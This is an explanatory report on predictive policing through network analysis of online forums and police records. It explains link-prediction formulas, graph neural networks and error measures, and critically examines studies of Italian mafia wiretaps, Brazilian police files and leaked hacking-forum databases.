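# Predictive policing by network analysis of online communities: accuracy, error costs and bias

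## What are police looking for in the connections of an online community?

Predictive policing uses statistics to choose which places or people police focus on. *Predictive Policing* (Perry, McInnis and colleagues, 2013), a guide for police departments from the American research institute RAND, sorts the methods into four categories. Some predict crimes, some predict offenders, some predict victims, and some try to identify who committed a past crime.

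Most of the public argument has been about forecasts for places and individuals. PredPol, once the most widely used predictive policing product in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to forecast property crime in map squares about 500 feet across. Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in violence, as shooter or victim. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that reviewed both systems in 2026, reports that by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to interest the police. Chicago dropped the list in 2019.

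The subject here is how police forces, intelligence units and their suppliers also try to predict relationships between accounts on forums and social networks. They look at pairs or sets of accounts to work out whether a seller deals with a particular buyer, which accounts work together, and who stands in the middle. "Prediction" is a slightly misleading word, because investigators are often guessing at relationships that may already exist but are missing from their records.

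Police have to guess at these connections because public pages show little of a deal. *Understanding and Detecting Private Interactions in Underground Forums* (Sun, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2019) describes a sale on Nulled.io, a hacking forum, using a leaked copy of the forum's database. The vendor publicly advertised cracked accounts for a VPN service (software that hides a user's location) at $5 each, without payment or delivery details. In a private exchange, the buyer asked for a Bitcoin address, paid, and got a username and password. An investigator with only the public pages would see the advertisement and a line of praise that the buyer left at the vendor's request, and most deals leave less public evidence than that.

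### Turning a forum into a network

A forum consists of boards on broad subjects, threads inside the boards, and posts inside the threads. Many forums also let members send private messages, and some keep reputation scores or a record of trades. To turn this into a network, an analyst treats each account as a node and chooses what counts as a link, or recorded connection, between two nodes. A link might be a reply, a post in the same thread, a follow, a private message or a completed trade. This choice determines much of what any model can find.

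In an invented thread with five members, Ana opens by asking which VPN to use. Ben answers Ana, Cal answers Ben, Dee answers Ana, and finally Eli thanks Dee. Outside the thread, Ben follows Dee, and Eli sends private messages to Ana and Cal and buys an account from Cal. Here are the links among these five people under seven different rules.

| What counts as a link | Links | Who looks best connected | Where that leaves Cal and Eli, who traded |
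|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 4 | Ana, Ben and Dee | Opposite ends of a chain, four steps apart |
| Any post, linked to the thread's starter | 4 | Ana | Two steps apart, through Ana |
| Any post, linked to the previous poster | 4 | Ben, Cal and Dee | Two steps apart, through Dee |
| Posting in the same thread | 10 | Everyone equally | Direct link |
| Follow | 1 | Ben and Dee | No path between them |
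| Private message | 2 | Eli | Direct link |
| Trade | 1 | Cal and Eli | Direct link |

The direct-reply rule puts the only two people who did business as far apart as the thread allows. The same-thread rule connects them, but it also connects every other pair, so the link carries almost no information.

Analysts often cannot choose how to define a connection, because many forums do not record who replied to whom. In *Differences in structure and dynamics of networks*, Zamani, Rabbani and colleagues (2019) compared public and dark web forums. Where a forum displayed replies, they used these as links, with a direction and a weight for frequency. Elsewhere they linked users who shared threads. For one forum they required at least two shared threads within a month, which is a sensible way to reduce links from chance encounters. Analysts also try to reconstruct missing replies by tying each post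 to the thread's starter or to the previous poster. In *Prompt-Based Learning for Thread Structure Prediction in Cybersecurity Forums*, Kashihara et al. (2023) argue that both methods rely on considerable assumptions and probably misrepresent the social structure, although recent work widely uses the previous-poster rule.

Both common ways of linking members of an online community can misrepresent who interacts with whom. *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change* (2021), which uses Reddit data, notes that linking people who reply to each other may undercount interaction, since people also read the posts around the one they answer. Linking everyone who posts in the same thread may overcount it, since nobody talks to everyone in a thread of a thousand posts. *A Graph-based Stratified Sampling Methodology for the Analysis of (Underground) Forums* (2023) uses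 an even looser rule, which connects two members if they posted in different threads of the same board.

Linking people because they posted in the same thread can greatly overcount their associates. *Understand your shady neighborhood* (Manatova, DeVries and Samtani, 2024) linked everyone in a thread to its starter and to each other on five hacker forums. On one of them, Antionline, the 11,459 users had an average of 858 links each, counting incoming and outgoing links separately. That is far more than the number of associates anyone has on a message board. *Under the Underground* (Overdorf, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) found in leaked forum databases that fewer than 5% of users who took part in the same public thread ever messaged each other privately.

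### What the models produce

Whatever rule defines a link, police can ask for three kinds of flag, which mark a pair, a group or a person for someone to look at.

One thing police look for is possible links between accounts that have no recorded connection. Zhou (2021), in *Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction*, distinguishes missing links, which exist but are absent from the data, from future links, which have not yet formed. Methods for predicting links range from counting shared contacts to training a classifier on known cases. Sun and colleagues built a classifier for Nulled.io that uses only public information about two users to estimate whether they have exchanged private messages. An investigator who has identified one vendor could use such estimates to decide which of several hundred commenters to look at first.

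Another is a suspected group. In a network, the usual definition is a set of accounts with many links among themselves and few to everyone else, and an algorithm that divides a network in this way performs what researchers call community detection. Links are not the only basis for it. HADES, a system from Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026), in *Can We Unmask the Underground?*, works from language:

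1. It strings together each user's name, reputation, threads and replies into one long text.
2. A language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar users lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring users.
4. A second language model reads representative posts from each group and writes a label for it, so that an analyst gets a list of topics instead of a list of numbers.

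The aim is to find small groups, some with fewer than 100 users, whose members rarely interact in public. A police unit working on phishing (the theft of passwords through fake messages) could start from the group with that label and look for people who supply tools to its suspects. But the members of a HADES group may never have communicated with each other. They certainly share a way of writing about a subject, but a student or victim of phishing may write about it in the same way.

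Police also look for a ranked list of people to investigate. *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (Boekhout, Blokland and Takes, 2023) tested which scores best identified successful vendors among forum users of Evolution, a dark web market for drugs and stolen card details that ran from January 2014 to March 2015. Activity, measured by the number of topics a user engaged in, did best. Adding betweenness centrality, a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others, improved the result and picked out vendors who posted only moderately. High betweenness also tended to precede commercial success, so it could serve as a warning sign. A cybercrime team that can investigate only fifty of many thousands of accounts would start at the top of such a list.

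Leiden University's *Predicting crime in dark web forum networks*, a project funded by the Dutch police research programme Politie & Wetenschap from 2021 to 2025, set out to deliver prototype software that gives police early warning of offences. The researchers analyse patterns in how users interact and do not need to read the messages, so the method still works when these are encrypted or in a difficult language. This helps investigators, but it also means that a person can be ranked higher without having written anything suspicious.

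### Where the data come from, and what is missing

Most published research uses crawled pages, which a program downloads as a visitor or registered member would. The best-known archive is CrimeBB, with about 110 million posts by 6 million members of 36 forums; Hassane Amadou and colleagues took their data from it. A crawl contains no private messages, and it tends to miss sections that administrators reserve for trusted members. Some forums require an invitation from an existing member. *THREAT/crawl* (2022), which presents a crawling tool, describes a forum that hides content until the visitor has interacted several times in the thread.

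Pages can also be missing from a crawl. In *Automatic User Profiling in Darknet Markets* (2022), many thousands of threads and user profiles were absent from the latest crawl of each forum, possibly because a download failed, coverage was incomplete or an administrator hid a discussion. Careful cleaning helps with some of this. In *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014–2015)* (Boekhout, Blokland and Takes, 2023), only 3,525 posts, or 0.69%, are missing from within threads. It was harder to link identities, because nothing in the crawled files connected a forum account to a vendor account on the same market, so the researchers matched them by username. Cleaning can also remove information. Hassane Amadou and colleagues filtered out all non-Latin characters, so anything a member wrote in Cyrillic or Arabic script is missing from the profile.

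Leaked databases include private messages, the largest gap in crawled data. The Nulled.io leak covers January 2015 to May 2016 and holds 599,085 member profiles with email and IP addresses, about 3.5 million public posts and 800,593 private messages. After excluding welcome notes and warnings from the system and moderators, Sun and colleagues had 43,518 pairs of users who had been in private contact. Trading was the purpose of 33.2% of private threads and 13.4% of public ones, so a crawl undercounts the activity police most want to find. However, leaks are rare, and each is a snapshot of one forum over one period. They also don't show who is behind an account. Sun and colleagues found that 37 of 1,165 PayPal accounts were shared by several forum users, and the users sharing each account were probably one person trying to look like several.

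Police can also seize the server, which gives them the fullest record. In March 2026 agencies from 14 countries shut down LeakBase, a forum for stolen data. The Department of Justice's *United States Leads Dismantlement of One of the World's Largest Hacker Forums* lists the data seized, which included user accounts, posts, credit details, private messages and IP logs. According to Help Net Security's *LeakBase cybercrime forum with 142,000 users taken down in global operation*, the forum had 32,000 posts and more than 215,000 private messages. A crawler collecting the posts would have missed the private messages, nearly seven for every post. The first wave of arrests, searches and interviews concerned 37 of the most active users. Even a seized server lacks what members said elsewhere. On Nulled.io, for example, many people with money-making schemes asked to continue on Skype or another messenger.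 The record also stops on the day of the seizure, though members may move to another forum.

Commercial monitoring tools sell access to posts that a company has already collected from many sites. *Using AI to identify cybercrime masterminds*, by the security firm Sophos, describes how researchers drew 11,558 posts by 4,441 people on 124 forums from one such search engine, Flare. They kept 2,321 people after filtering and grouped them by algorithm. Their search covered only posts that mentioned a catalogued software flaw, so it missed any fraudster who never named one. Customers also depend on the vendor's choice of sites and have little means of checking what the vendor failed to collect. These services also monitor more than criminal forums. Focal News' *ICE Plans Real-Time Social Media Surveillance, Berkeley Investigation Reveals* (2026) describes a US Homeland Security plan for contractors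 to monitor social media in real time, where nearly everyone under observation is an ordinary user.

### Counting the mistakes

Most of these models give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold produces more flags. Zhou notes that there is generally no reasonable way to determine the right value from the data alone. The right threshold depends on how many flags a police unit can check and how much harm a wrong flag does.

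A false positive is a mistaken flag, such as one on an innocent person, a group that doesn't exist, or a link between two accounts that never had any contact. Two measures of how often a system makes this mistake are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases, such as pairs of accounts with no real connection, that the system flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. An officer who receives a flag needs to know the precision, because it gives the chance that the flag is right. A system can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision.

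The reason is the base rate, the share of all examined cases that really are what the system looks for. On a large forum, almost any two accounts have never dealt with each other, so the base rate for dealing is tiny. The opposite failure is missing real cases, which is measured by recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. When recall is low, most of the real connections go unnoticed. Researchers often report none of these and instead give the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models but less useful to an officer.

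All of these measures require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. To test guessed links, researchers usually hide some of the known links, often a tenth, and check whether the model recovers them. Zhou warns that links missing in real life may differ from links hidden at random, since contacts between little-known accounts are the most likely to go unrecorded. Manatova and colleagues consider ground truth for groups unattainable on hacker forums and judge their algorithms by the shape of the groups instead. Leaked messages do not always provide ground truth either. Overdorf and colleagues read 330 pairs of a public post and a private message to its author, to decide whether the post had prompted the message, and marked 47% of the pairs "unclear".

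## How does a model guess a link that investigators have not seen?

Police almost never record every contact in a group. Suspects swap SIM cards, use different phones for different people or pass messages through a go-between, and no unit has the staff to listen to every line. Link prediction estimates the missing contacts from the recorded ones, and can work from only a list of who contacted whom.

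Researchers have tried these methods on several sets of police and court records, all of them offline: phone taps, meetings, corruption cases and intelligence files. The formulas would work the same way on forum replies or follows, but their accuracy there could differ.

### Counting shared contacts

In a small invented case, police record nine links among seven people. Gus is in contact with Hana, Ivo, Jo, Kim and Lev. Hana is also in contact with Ivo, Jo and Kim, and Lev with Ned. The other twelve pairs have no recorded link, and a detective wants to know which to check first.

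The simplest score counts common neighbours, the people to whom both members of a pair have a link:

CN(x, y) = |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|

Γ(x) is the set of people with a link to x, and the vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Ivo and Jo both have links to Gus and Hana, so the pair scores 2. Gus and Ned share only Lev, so they score 1. The reasoning is that people with many acquaintances in common have usually met or soon will.

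A shared contact is weaker evidence if that person is in contact with everyone. Two people who phone the same pizzeria have probably never met. The resource allocation score deals with this by giving each common neighbour z a value of one divided by z's degree, k(z):

RA(x, y) = Σ 1/k(z), added up over every common neighbour z

Gus has five links and Hana has four, so Ivo and Jo score 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45. Lev has two links, so Gus and Ned score 1/2 = 0.50 and now look like the better lead.

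Both scores are zero for any pair more than two steps apart. The Katz index also counts longer routes, at a discount:

Katz(x, y) = β·w₁ + β²·w₂ + β³·w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the number of one-step routes between x and y, w₂ the number of two-step routes, and so on. For an unlinked pair, w₁ is zero and w₂ is the number of common neighbours. The small number β makes each extra step count for less. With β = 0.1, a two-step route adds 0.01 and a three-step route adds 0.001. Ivo can reach Jo in two steps through Gus or through Hana, and in three steps through both of them in either order, which gives 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.022. Longer routes together add about 0.002. If β is too large, the sum grows without limit. In this network, β has to stay below about 0.32.

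| Unlinked pair | Common neighbours | Resource allocation | Katz index, up to three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo and Jo | 2 | 0.45 | 0.022 |
| Hana and Lev | 1 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| Gus and Ned | 1 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Hana and Ned | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The scores only put the pairs in order, and when the formulas disagree, someone has to decide which one to trust.

### Seventeen guesses from Italian phone taps

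Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues (2016), in *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, tried these formulas on Operation Oversize, an Italian case against a group tied to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Between 2000 and 2006, police investigated more than 50 suspects for drug trafficking, homicide and robbery. The wiretap records produced a network of 182 people, with 247 links between pairs who had at least one recorded phone call.

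Berlusconi and colleagues also had the networks from two later stages of the case, the arrest warrant (189 links) and the judgment (113 links). Between the wiretaps and the warrant, police had dropped 58 links as marginal. One man, for instance, had phoned several dealers to arrange small purchases but took no part in the trafficking. The researchers reasoned that if the dropped links join people who share few contacts, then unlinked pairs who share many contacts may well have links that the police missed.

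The data supported the first half of that argument. The average link in the wiretap network had 0.789 common neighbours, and the average dropped link had 0.397. When the researchers drew 58 random links 100,000 times, fewer than 1% of the draws had a lower average than the dropped links. Link betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through a link, did not distinguish the dropped links from the rest. The second half is an assumption. Police may discard links between people with few common neighbours, but that does not mean any two people with many common neighbours have been in touch.

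The researchers scored 16,224 unlinked pairs by their number of common neighbours. A threshold of four common neighbours gave 3 predicted links, three gave 17, and two gave 100. They chose three and reported a "reliability" of about 0.90. This means that about 90% of the recorded links have fewer than three common neighbours, not that a predicted link has a 90% chance of being real. The threshold would therefore have found only about one in ten of the links that police recorded. If the missing links resemble the recorded ones, the method overlooks most of them.

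Berlusconi and colleagues then went back to the court papers to look for signs of the 17 predicted links, and they found support for 16. The quality of that support varies a lot:

- Police intercepted a call in which one dealer told another member of the group that a third man had been arrested. This is decent evidence that the dealer knew the third man, whom the formula had paired with him.
- The formula paired the boss's son, who ran the trafficking while his father was in jail, with another of the main traffickers. The researchers judged it highly probable, given their roles, that the two knew each other.
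- It paired a suspect's wife with a dealer from whom her husband bought cocaine. She knew about the trade and discussed drug debts by phone, so the researchers concluded that the two may have known each other.
- It linked three drug retailers in the province of Lecco to one another. The support was that they worked in the same area and bought from the same wholesalers.

The evidence on the retailers is close to circular. The formula based its prediction partly on the wholesalers they shared, which it counted as common neighbours, so finding those wholesalers in the court papers adds little support. The formula also predicted a link between each of the three retailers and a more senior trafficker, but they dealt with him through his subordinates, and police never confirmed any direct contact.

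The researchers judged the evidence themselves, knowing which pairs the formula had picked. They did not report doing the same search for a random set of low-scoring pairs, which would have shown how often a careful reader can find a reason why two people in one drug case might have met. I would guess that happens fairly often. They acknowledge that the case did not allow conclusive verification. The result of 16 out of 17 therefore means that 16 pairs plausibly knew each other, not that the formula had a precision of 94%. Knowing each other is also much less than the joint illegal activity that the paper's abstract suggests.

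Resource allocation is a useful check because it flagged the same number of pairs in the same network. Only 5 of its top 17 pairs were also on the first list. The researchers found no strong evidence for the other 12, so at most 5 of its 17 flags had strong support. Some of the 12 may still be real links, since a missing record does not prove that two people never spoke.

The resource allocation formula probably failed because of go-betweens. In the invented case, it ranked Gus and Ned highest because Lev, their shared contact, was in touch with hardly anyone else. But if Lev's job is to carry messages between them, Gus and Ned have good reason not to talk directly. Berlusconi and colleagues found this pattern in the real network, where the formula predicted a direct link between two well-connected suspects although one man seemed to act as their broker. A detective who had started with resource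 allocation instead of common neighbours would have got a mostly different list of leads, and could not have told from the scores that it was the worse one.

Two further methods mostly agreed with common neighbours. The Katz index gave the same 17 pairs when β was below 0.06. When β was 0.1, it replaced four of them with others for which the researchers also found support. The structural perturbation method, which removes a few links at random and uses the effect to work out which absent links would fit the network's overall pattern, gave between 11 and 14 of the 17. The Katz index's agreement is not independent confirmation, because when β is small the index is almost entirely a count of common neighbours.

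### Meetings are easier than phone calls

Whether a formula works also depends on what counts as a link. In *Robust Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, Calderoni, Catanese and colleagues (2020) built two networks from a court order in Operation Montagna, which investigated Sicilian Mafia families and ended in 2007. One network linked people who had met and contained 101 people and 256 links. The other linked people who had phoned each other and contained 100 people and 124 links. Only 47 people appeared in both.

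The researchers hid a tenth of the links at a time, scored the pairs and calculated the AUC. They repeated this 50 times. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the AUC; for the Katz index, it gives the full range across five settings of the discount. Preferential attachment multiplies the degrees of the two people, so pairs in which both have many contacts score highest.

| Method | AUC on meetings | AUC on phone calls |
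|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 0.938–0.953 | 0.595–0.634 |
| Katz index | 0.927–0.965 | 0.696–0.778 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.754–0.789 | 0.872–0.913 |

The common neighbours method predicted links very well for meetings but not much better than guessing for phone calls. A meeting can bring several people together at once, so people who meet tend to share many contacts. A phone call joins two people, and in the Montagna data a suspect's contacts seldom called each other.

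The best method for phone calls ignored shared contacts and favoured people with many links. This may be partly because a wiretap records only calls on the tapped line, so every recorded link has at least one end on a line that police chose to monitor. If one of those links is hidden, a formula that favours people with many recorded calls will tend to find it again. That would make the formula good at recovering links police had already recorded, but of little use for finding contacts between two people whose phones nobody tapped.

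A method can have an AUC of about 0.95 on meetings and still find almost none of the real links at a particular threshold. Calderoni and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5. The methods that look only at immediate neighbours, including common neighbours, then had a recall of about zero. They labelled nearly every pair "no link", which was usually correct because nearly every pair in the network is unlinked.

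Calderoni and colleagues also tested how incomplete police data affects the scores. They treated each recorded network as a partial copy of a true one and added links assumed to be missing. To choose these links, they ranked the unlinked pairs by how likely each was to be a real link, using shared contacts in one version and chance in another. They kept the top half and added a random selection from it at levels of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. Then they measured how far the scores moved relative to their original size.

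In the meeting network, adding links at random changed the scores most. At one setting, adding 5% more links changed the Katz scores by about as much as their original size. Adding links between people who shared contacts changed the scores less. In the phone-call network, where the researchers added links by preferential attachment, the scores changed by 11–13% with 1% more links and by 23–30% with 15% more. The researchers conclude that predictions can be robust if the gaps are small and follow some regular pattern. But they measured only how much the scores changed, not whether the new predictions were more or less accurate. They also assumed that police knew every person in the network and were missing only links.

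### Learning what a link looks like

A formula fixes in advance what makes a link likely. The alternative is to let a program learn this from examples. node2vec, a widely used method, does the first part of the job by turning each person into an embedding. With a classifier added, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Starting from each person, the program takes short random walks along the links, as if passing a note from contact to contact.
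2. It adjusts the embeddings so that people who often turn up in the same walks end up close together.
3. For any pair, it multiplies the two embeddings number by number to get a description of the pair.
4. A classifier studies the descriptions of known links and of random unlinked pairs, and learns to turn a description into a probability.

Suppose Ivo's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), Jo's is (0.8, 0.3) and Ned's is (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings are much longer; those in the study below had 256 numbers. Multiplying the embeddings number by number gives a description of each pair, (0.72, 0.06) for Ivo and Jo and (0.09, 0.18) for Ivo and Ned. Say the classifier has learned to multiply both numbers in a description by 4, add them and subtract 2. The totals are 1.12 for Ivo and Jo and −0.92 for Ivo and Ned. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t), turns these totals into link probabilities of 0.75 and 0.28.

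Lopes, da Cunha and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Partners in Criminal Networks*, applied this to three networks from Spain and Brazil. Two covered political corruption and linked any two people involved in the same scandal. The Spanish one had 2,695 people and 437 scandals, and the Brazilian one had 404 people and 65 scandals. The third came from the intelligence files of the Brazilian Federal Police and had 23,666 people, all criminals or suspects, linked by a shared investigation or a personal relationship that investigators had uncovered.

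The researchers hid 10% of the links, mixed them with an equal number of random unlinked pairs, and had the classifier identify which pairs were linked. It was right about 98% of the time on the Spanish corruption data, 96% on the Brazilian corruption data and 87% on the police files. Guessing would have scored 50%. In real networks, a far smaller share of pairs are linked, so these percentages do not show how often the links it predicts for an officer would be real.

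Hidden links in the corruption networks are easy to guess because the researchers linked everyone involved in the same scandal. If ten people took part, each has a link to the other nine. If one link is hidden, the two people still share eight neighbours, so a program only has to notice that they belong to the same tight cluster. The false pairs are easy as well, because two people drawn at random from 2,695 are usually from different scandals. Accuracy on these networks barely improved once the program had about 60% of the links, which Lopes and colleagues attribute to redundancy, meaning that much of the network repeats information available elsewhere in it. In effect, the test measures whether a program can put a person back into a known scandal, not whether it can find a partnership that investigators never suspected, which is harder.

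The police files have less of this redundancy, and accuracy on them kept rising with every extra link. The 87% figure is the most relevant of the three to police work.

Lopes and colleagues also tested forecasting on the corruption networks. They trained the program on scandals up to a given year and tested it on later links among people already in the network. Half of the test pairs were again real links. On the Spanish data the program was right more than 80% of the time in most years. On the Brazilian data it did no better than chance before 2003 and was right about 65% of the time afterwards. The researchers warn that results from hiding and recovering links may not carry over to networks that change with time, which is a problem for anyone using such results to predict crime.

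### Family or accomplice?

A model can guess what kind of relationship a link represents. The Brazilian police had labelled 17,827 links in their intelligence files as criminal, non-criminal (family or friends, for example) or mixed, such as two brothers in the same criminal investigation. Lopes and colleagues used node2vec to describe each link and then gave a hidden link the label of the most similar link with a known label.

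The program labelled 74% of links correctly overall. It was right for 81% of criminal links, 55% of mixed links and 77% of non-criminal links. It had only these three labels, so it must have labelled the other 23% of non-criminal links as criminal or mixed. Each test included about 430 relationships that the police had looked into and considered lawful, and the program marked roughly 100 of them as involving crime.

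The researchers note that the program mistook mixed links for criminal ones more often than for non-criminal ones. They consider this a good feature because a mixed relationship always involves a possible crime. That is reasonable for mixed links, but it doesn't help a sister or old school friend whose relationship is wrongly labelled criminal. An officer who sees only the label cannot tell these errors from correct results.

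### Graph neural networks

A node2vec embedding depends only on which people appear together in random walks. A graph neural network describes a person by combining the descriptions of that person's neighbours, and it learns how to combine them for its task. *Learning-based Link Prediction Methods Integrating Network Topological Features and Embedding Representations* (2025) describes such networks as a dominant approach to link prediction in recent years.

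Ribeiro, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Criminal Networks*, used a version named GraphSAGE. In each round, it updates the description h(u) of every person u in two steps:

m(u) = average of h(v) over a sample of u's neighbours v

new h(u) = ReLU(W · [h(u), m(u)])

The square brackets mean that the program puts the two lists of numbers end to end. W is a table of weights that the program learns from examples, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. In a simple example, each person's starting description is just their number of links. Ivo starts with 2, and his neighbours Gus and Hana have 5 and 4, an average of 4.5. If the learned weights are 0.5 and 0.2, Ivo's new value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.9. Ned starts with 1 and has one neighbour, Lev, with 2, so his new value is 0.9. After a second round, each value also reflects people two steps away.

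Ribeiro and colleagues ran two rounds, starting from node2vec embeddings. They then joined the descriptions of the two people in each pair and passed them through further layers to produce a probability that the two were linked. Like Lopes and colleagues, they used the same data and equal numbers of real and false links, but they hid 20% of the links instead of 10%. The table compares the accuracy of the two approaches.

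| Task | node2vec with a simple classifier | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden links, Spanish corruption | 98% | 99% |
| Hidden links, Brazilian corruption | 96% | 98% |
| Hidden links, police intelligence | 87% | 73% |
| Type of link, police intelligence | 74% | 99% |
| Future links, Spanish corruption | about 80% | about 90% |
| Future links, Brazilian corruption | about 65% | about 80% |

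The newer method did better on every task except recovering hidden links in the police files, where it did much worse. Ribeiro and colleagues think it needs more data to learn a network with so little redundancy, which is plausible, but they had no larger sample to test this on. Police would have to choose a method before knowing which kind of network they have, and the newer method is not necessarily the safer choice.

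The jump from 74% to 99% in identifying types of link is the most impressive result in the table. If it held up elsewhere, it would nearly remove the problem of lawful relationships being labelled as crime. But the correct answers are the police's own labels, so the program learned to reproduce police judgments, including any that were wrong. The researchers also held back links at random, so other links from the same investigation usually stayed in the training data. Holding back whole investigations would be a harder and more realistic test, because a new case has no labelled links for the program to learn from.

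The same study tried to predict which people would appear in a second scandal. The program was around 80% accurate on balanced tests, and it mostly erred by missing people who reoffended. In the Brazilian network up to 2011, it correctly identified everyone who did not reoffend but missed a quarter of those who did. Ribeiro and colleagues found such misses in every year they tested, and concluded that the structure of the network alone cannot fully explain who offends again.

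*CrimeGraphNet* (Yang, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.85 for a graph neural network against 0.67 for common neighbours, but I wouldn't rely on these figures. The data include New York arrest records and Chicago crime records, which are tables of incidents, not networks, and the paper doesn't explain who or what the nodes were or what counted as a link. It also gives a single set of results for three different datasets.

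### Who is in the network to begin with

All of these networks consist of people who were already in an investigation or a known scandal. Some were suspects, and others were in the files because they had been in contact with a suspect. In Oversize, police targeted a little over 50 suspects, but the wiretap network has 182 people. The Montagna networks also include people who had no part in any crime but had regular contact with the mafia families, for example through kinship.

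This helps the models a great deal, because a guess that two people in the same drug case know each other is likely to be right whatever the formula, unlike the same guess about two accounts on a forum with half a million members. The tests also include no large group of ordinary people, so they cannot show how often a method would connect a harmless user to a criminal one. Zhou's warning about links hidden at random applies here too, since police had already found every link that the researchers hid.

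Link prediction also cannot add a person whom police have missed. Calderoni and colleagues argue that this matters little in a long investigation, because police are unlikely to overlook an important criminal. A more recent study, *Garbage in garbage out?* (Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte, 2025), gives reason for doubt, although it tested methods that use a network to choose whom to arrest, not link prediction. It used four real networks, including a London youth gang and an 'Ndrangheta group. Yeung and colleagues deleted people at random, ranked the rest with each method, and measured how well removing the top-ranked people broke up the group.

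Even the leading methods became much less effective when 20% of the people were missing. Wrong links did far less harm unless they affected a large share of the people. If that also holds for other uses of these networks, link prediction addresses the smaller problem, because it suggests links only between people the police already have on file.

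## Can public forum activity show who deals with whom in private?

The tests on police files could only recover links that investigators already knew about. A harder test is occasionally possible when someone leaks a hacking forum's whole database, because researchers can make guesses from the public posts and check them against the private messages. On Twitter, researchers could similarly predict which accounts the company would suspend and then wait to see whether it did.

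There are few such tests, and most are old. The forum messages date from 2007 to 2016 and the Twitter accounts from 2015, so the results are evidence about those sites in those years.

### A shared thread is weak evidence of contact

Overdorf and colleagues had the leaked databases of three forums. L33tCrew and Carders were German forums for trading stolen payment cards. Nulled.io, where the VPN sale took place, covers hacking more generally.

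| Forum | Period covered | Members | Members who sent or received private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| L33tCrew | May 2007 – November 2009 | 18,834 | 7,687 (41%) |
| Carders | February 2009 – December 2010 | 8,425 | 4,290 (51%) |
| Nulled.io | January 2015 – May 2016 | 599,085 | 36,606 (6%) |

Posting in the same thread is a poor sign that two users talk in private. Overdorf and colleagues checked this first and gave up the approach, because fewer than 5% of users who posted in the same thread ever messaged each other. On Carders, only about half of the people who messaged each other privately had ever commented in the same thread. An investigator who treated a shared thread as a relationship there would have missed about half of the real contacts, and nearly all the pairs on the resulting list would never have messaged each other on the forum.

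Part of the reason is that a forum's rules can encourage meaningless replies. Nulled.io gave each member a "leecher" score, which fell when the member's threads attracted replies, and restricted members with high scores. Sun and colleagues found that most people who started threads therefore hid the valuable part of the post until the reader replied. Most replies were meaningless, such as "thx" or "ty", and two people who replied to the same thread may only have wanted the same free download.

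Starting a thread is a better sign of private business than replying to one. Of the members who started threads about ways to make money, 70% later received a private approach from another member, compared with 23% of those who replied to such threads.

A shared thread still raises the odds of contact. Nulled.io's members could form about 179 billion pairs, of which 43,518, or about one in four million, exchanged private messages. If even one in a hundred thread-sharing pairs had been in contact, that would be about 40,000 times the overall rate. A shared thread is therefore a reasonable way to narrow a search, but a poor reason to believe that two people know each other.

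Researchers still treat posting in the same thread as a sign of a relationship. In 2026, Hassane Amadou and colleagues tested HADES against a network of 16,111 HackForums users, in which they treated people who posted in the same thread as socially connected. They report that HADES can group people up to a year before a network method does. Because they built the network from shared threads, this means that HADES anticipated who would later post in the same threads. They did not check the groups against private messages.

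### Which posts draw a private message?

Overdorf and colleagues switched to an easier question, which was whether a public post would lead someone to send its author a private message. A program could learn this from a leak covering a few weeks and then score later posts, for which only public information exists. But even the leaked databases did not record which message answered which post, so the researchers had to build their own answer key from the timing:

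1. For each post, they measured the delay before every private message that its author later received. Many messages arrived within a few hours, and after that the numbers fell to a steady trickle.
2. They fitted a curve to these delays, f(x) = a₁e^(−b₁x) + a₂e^(−b₂x), where x is the delay. One term follows the steep early fall and the other the slow decline. They left out the steady trickle, which would have arrived without the post.
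3. For each post, they added up f(x) over all the messages that its author received afterwards.
4. If the total was above a threshold, they labelled the post as having drawn a message.

Suppose the curve is 100e^(−x) + 10e^(−0.1x), with x in hours (the numbers are invented). A post whose author gets messages half an hour and two hours later scores 70 + 22 = 92. A post whose author gets them ten and twenty hours later scores about 5. With a threshold of 90, only the first post counts as having drawn a message. With a threshold of zero, both posts count, and the label shows only that the author received a message at some point after posting.

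The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, to predict the label from public information, including the post's words, its number of views and replies, and the author's reputation and position in the public network. The AUC was between 0.65 and 0.77 when they trained and tested the model on the same forum. At best, it ranked a post that drew a message above one that did not about three times in four. The words mattered most, and using them alone worked almost as well as using everything.

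The AUC fell to 0.60 when the program was trained on one forum and tested on another. The test was a favourable one, because the two forums, Carders and L33tCrew, shared a language and a trade, and many L33tCrew members had moved to Carders after the leak. A leak from one forum will probably give police little help in predicting who deals with whom on another.

Overdorf and colleagues also report no decline in accuracy as the leak aged, although on L33tCrew it was 87% when the test began five weeks after the leak ended and 81% when it began forty weeks after. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. They had set the threshold as high as they could while keeping more than 10% of posts labelled as having drawn a message. If the share was close to 10%, always predicting "no message" would have been right almost 90% of the time.

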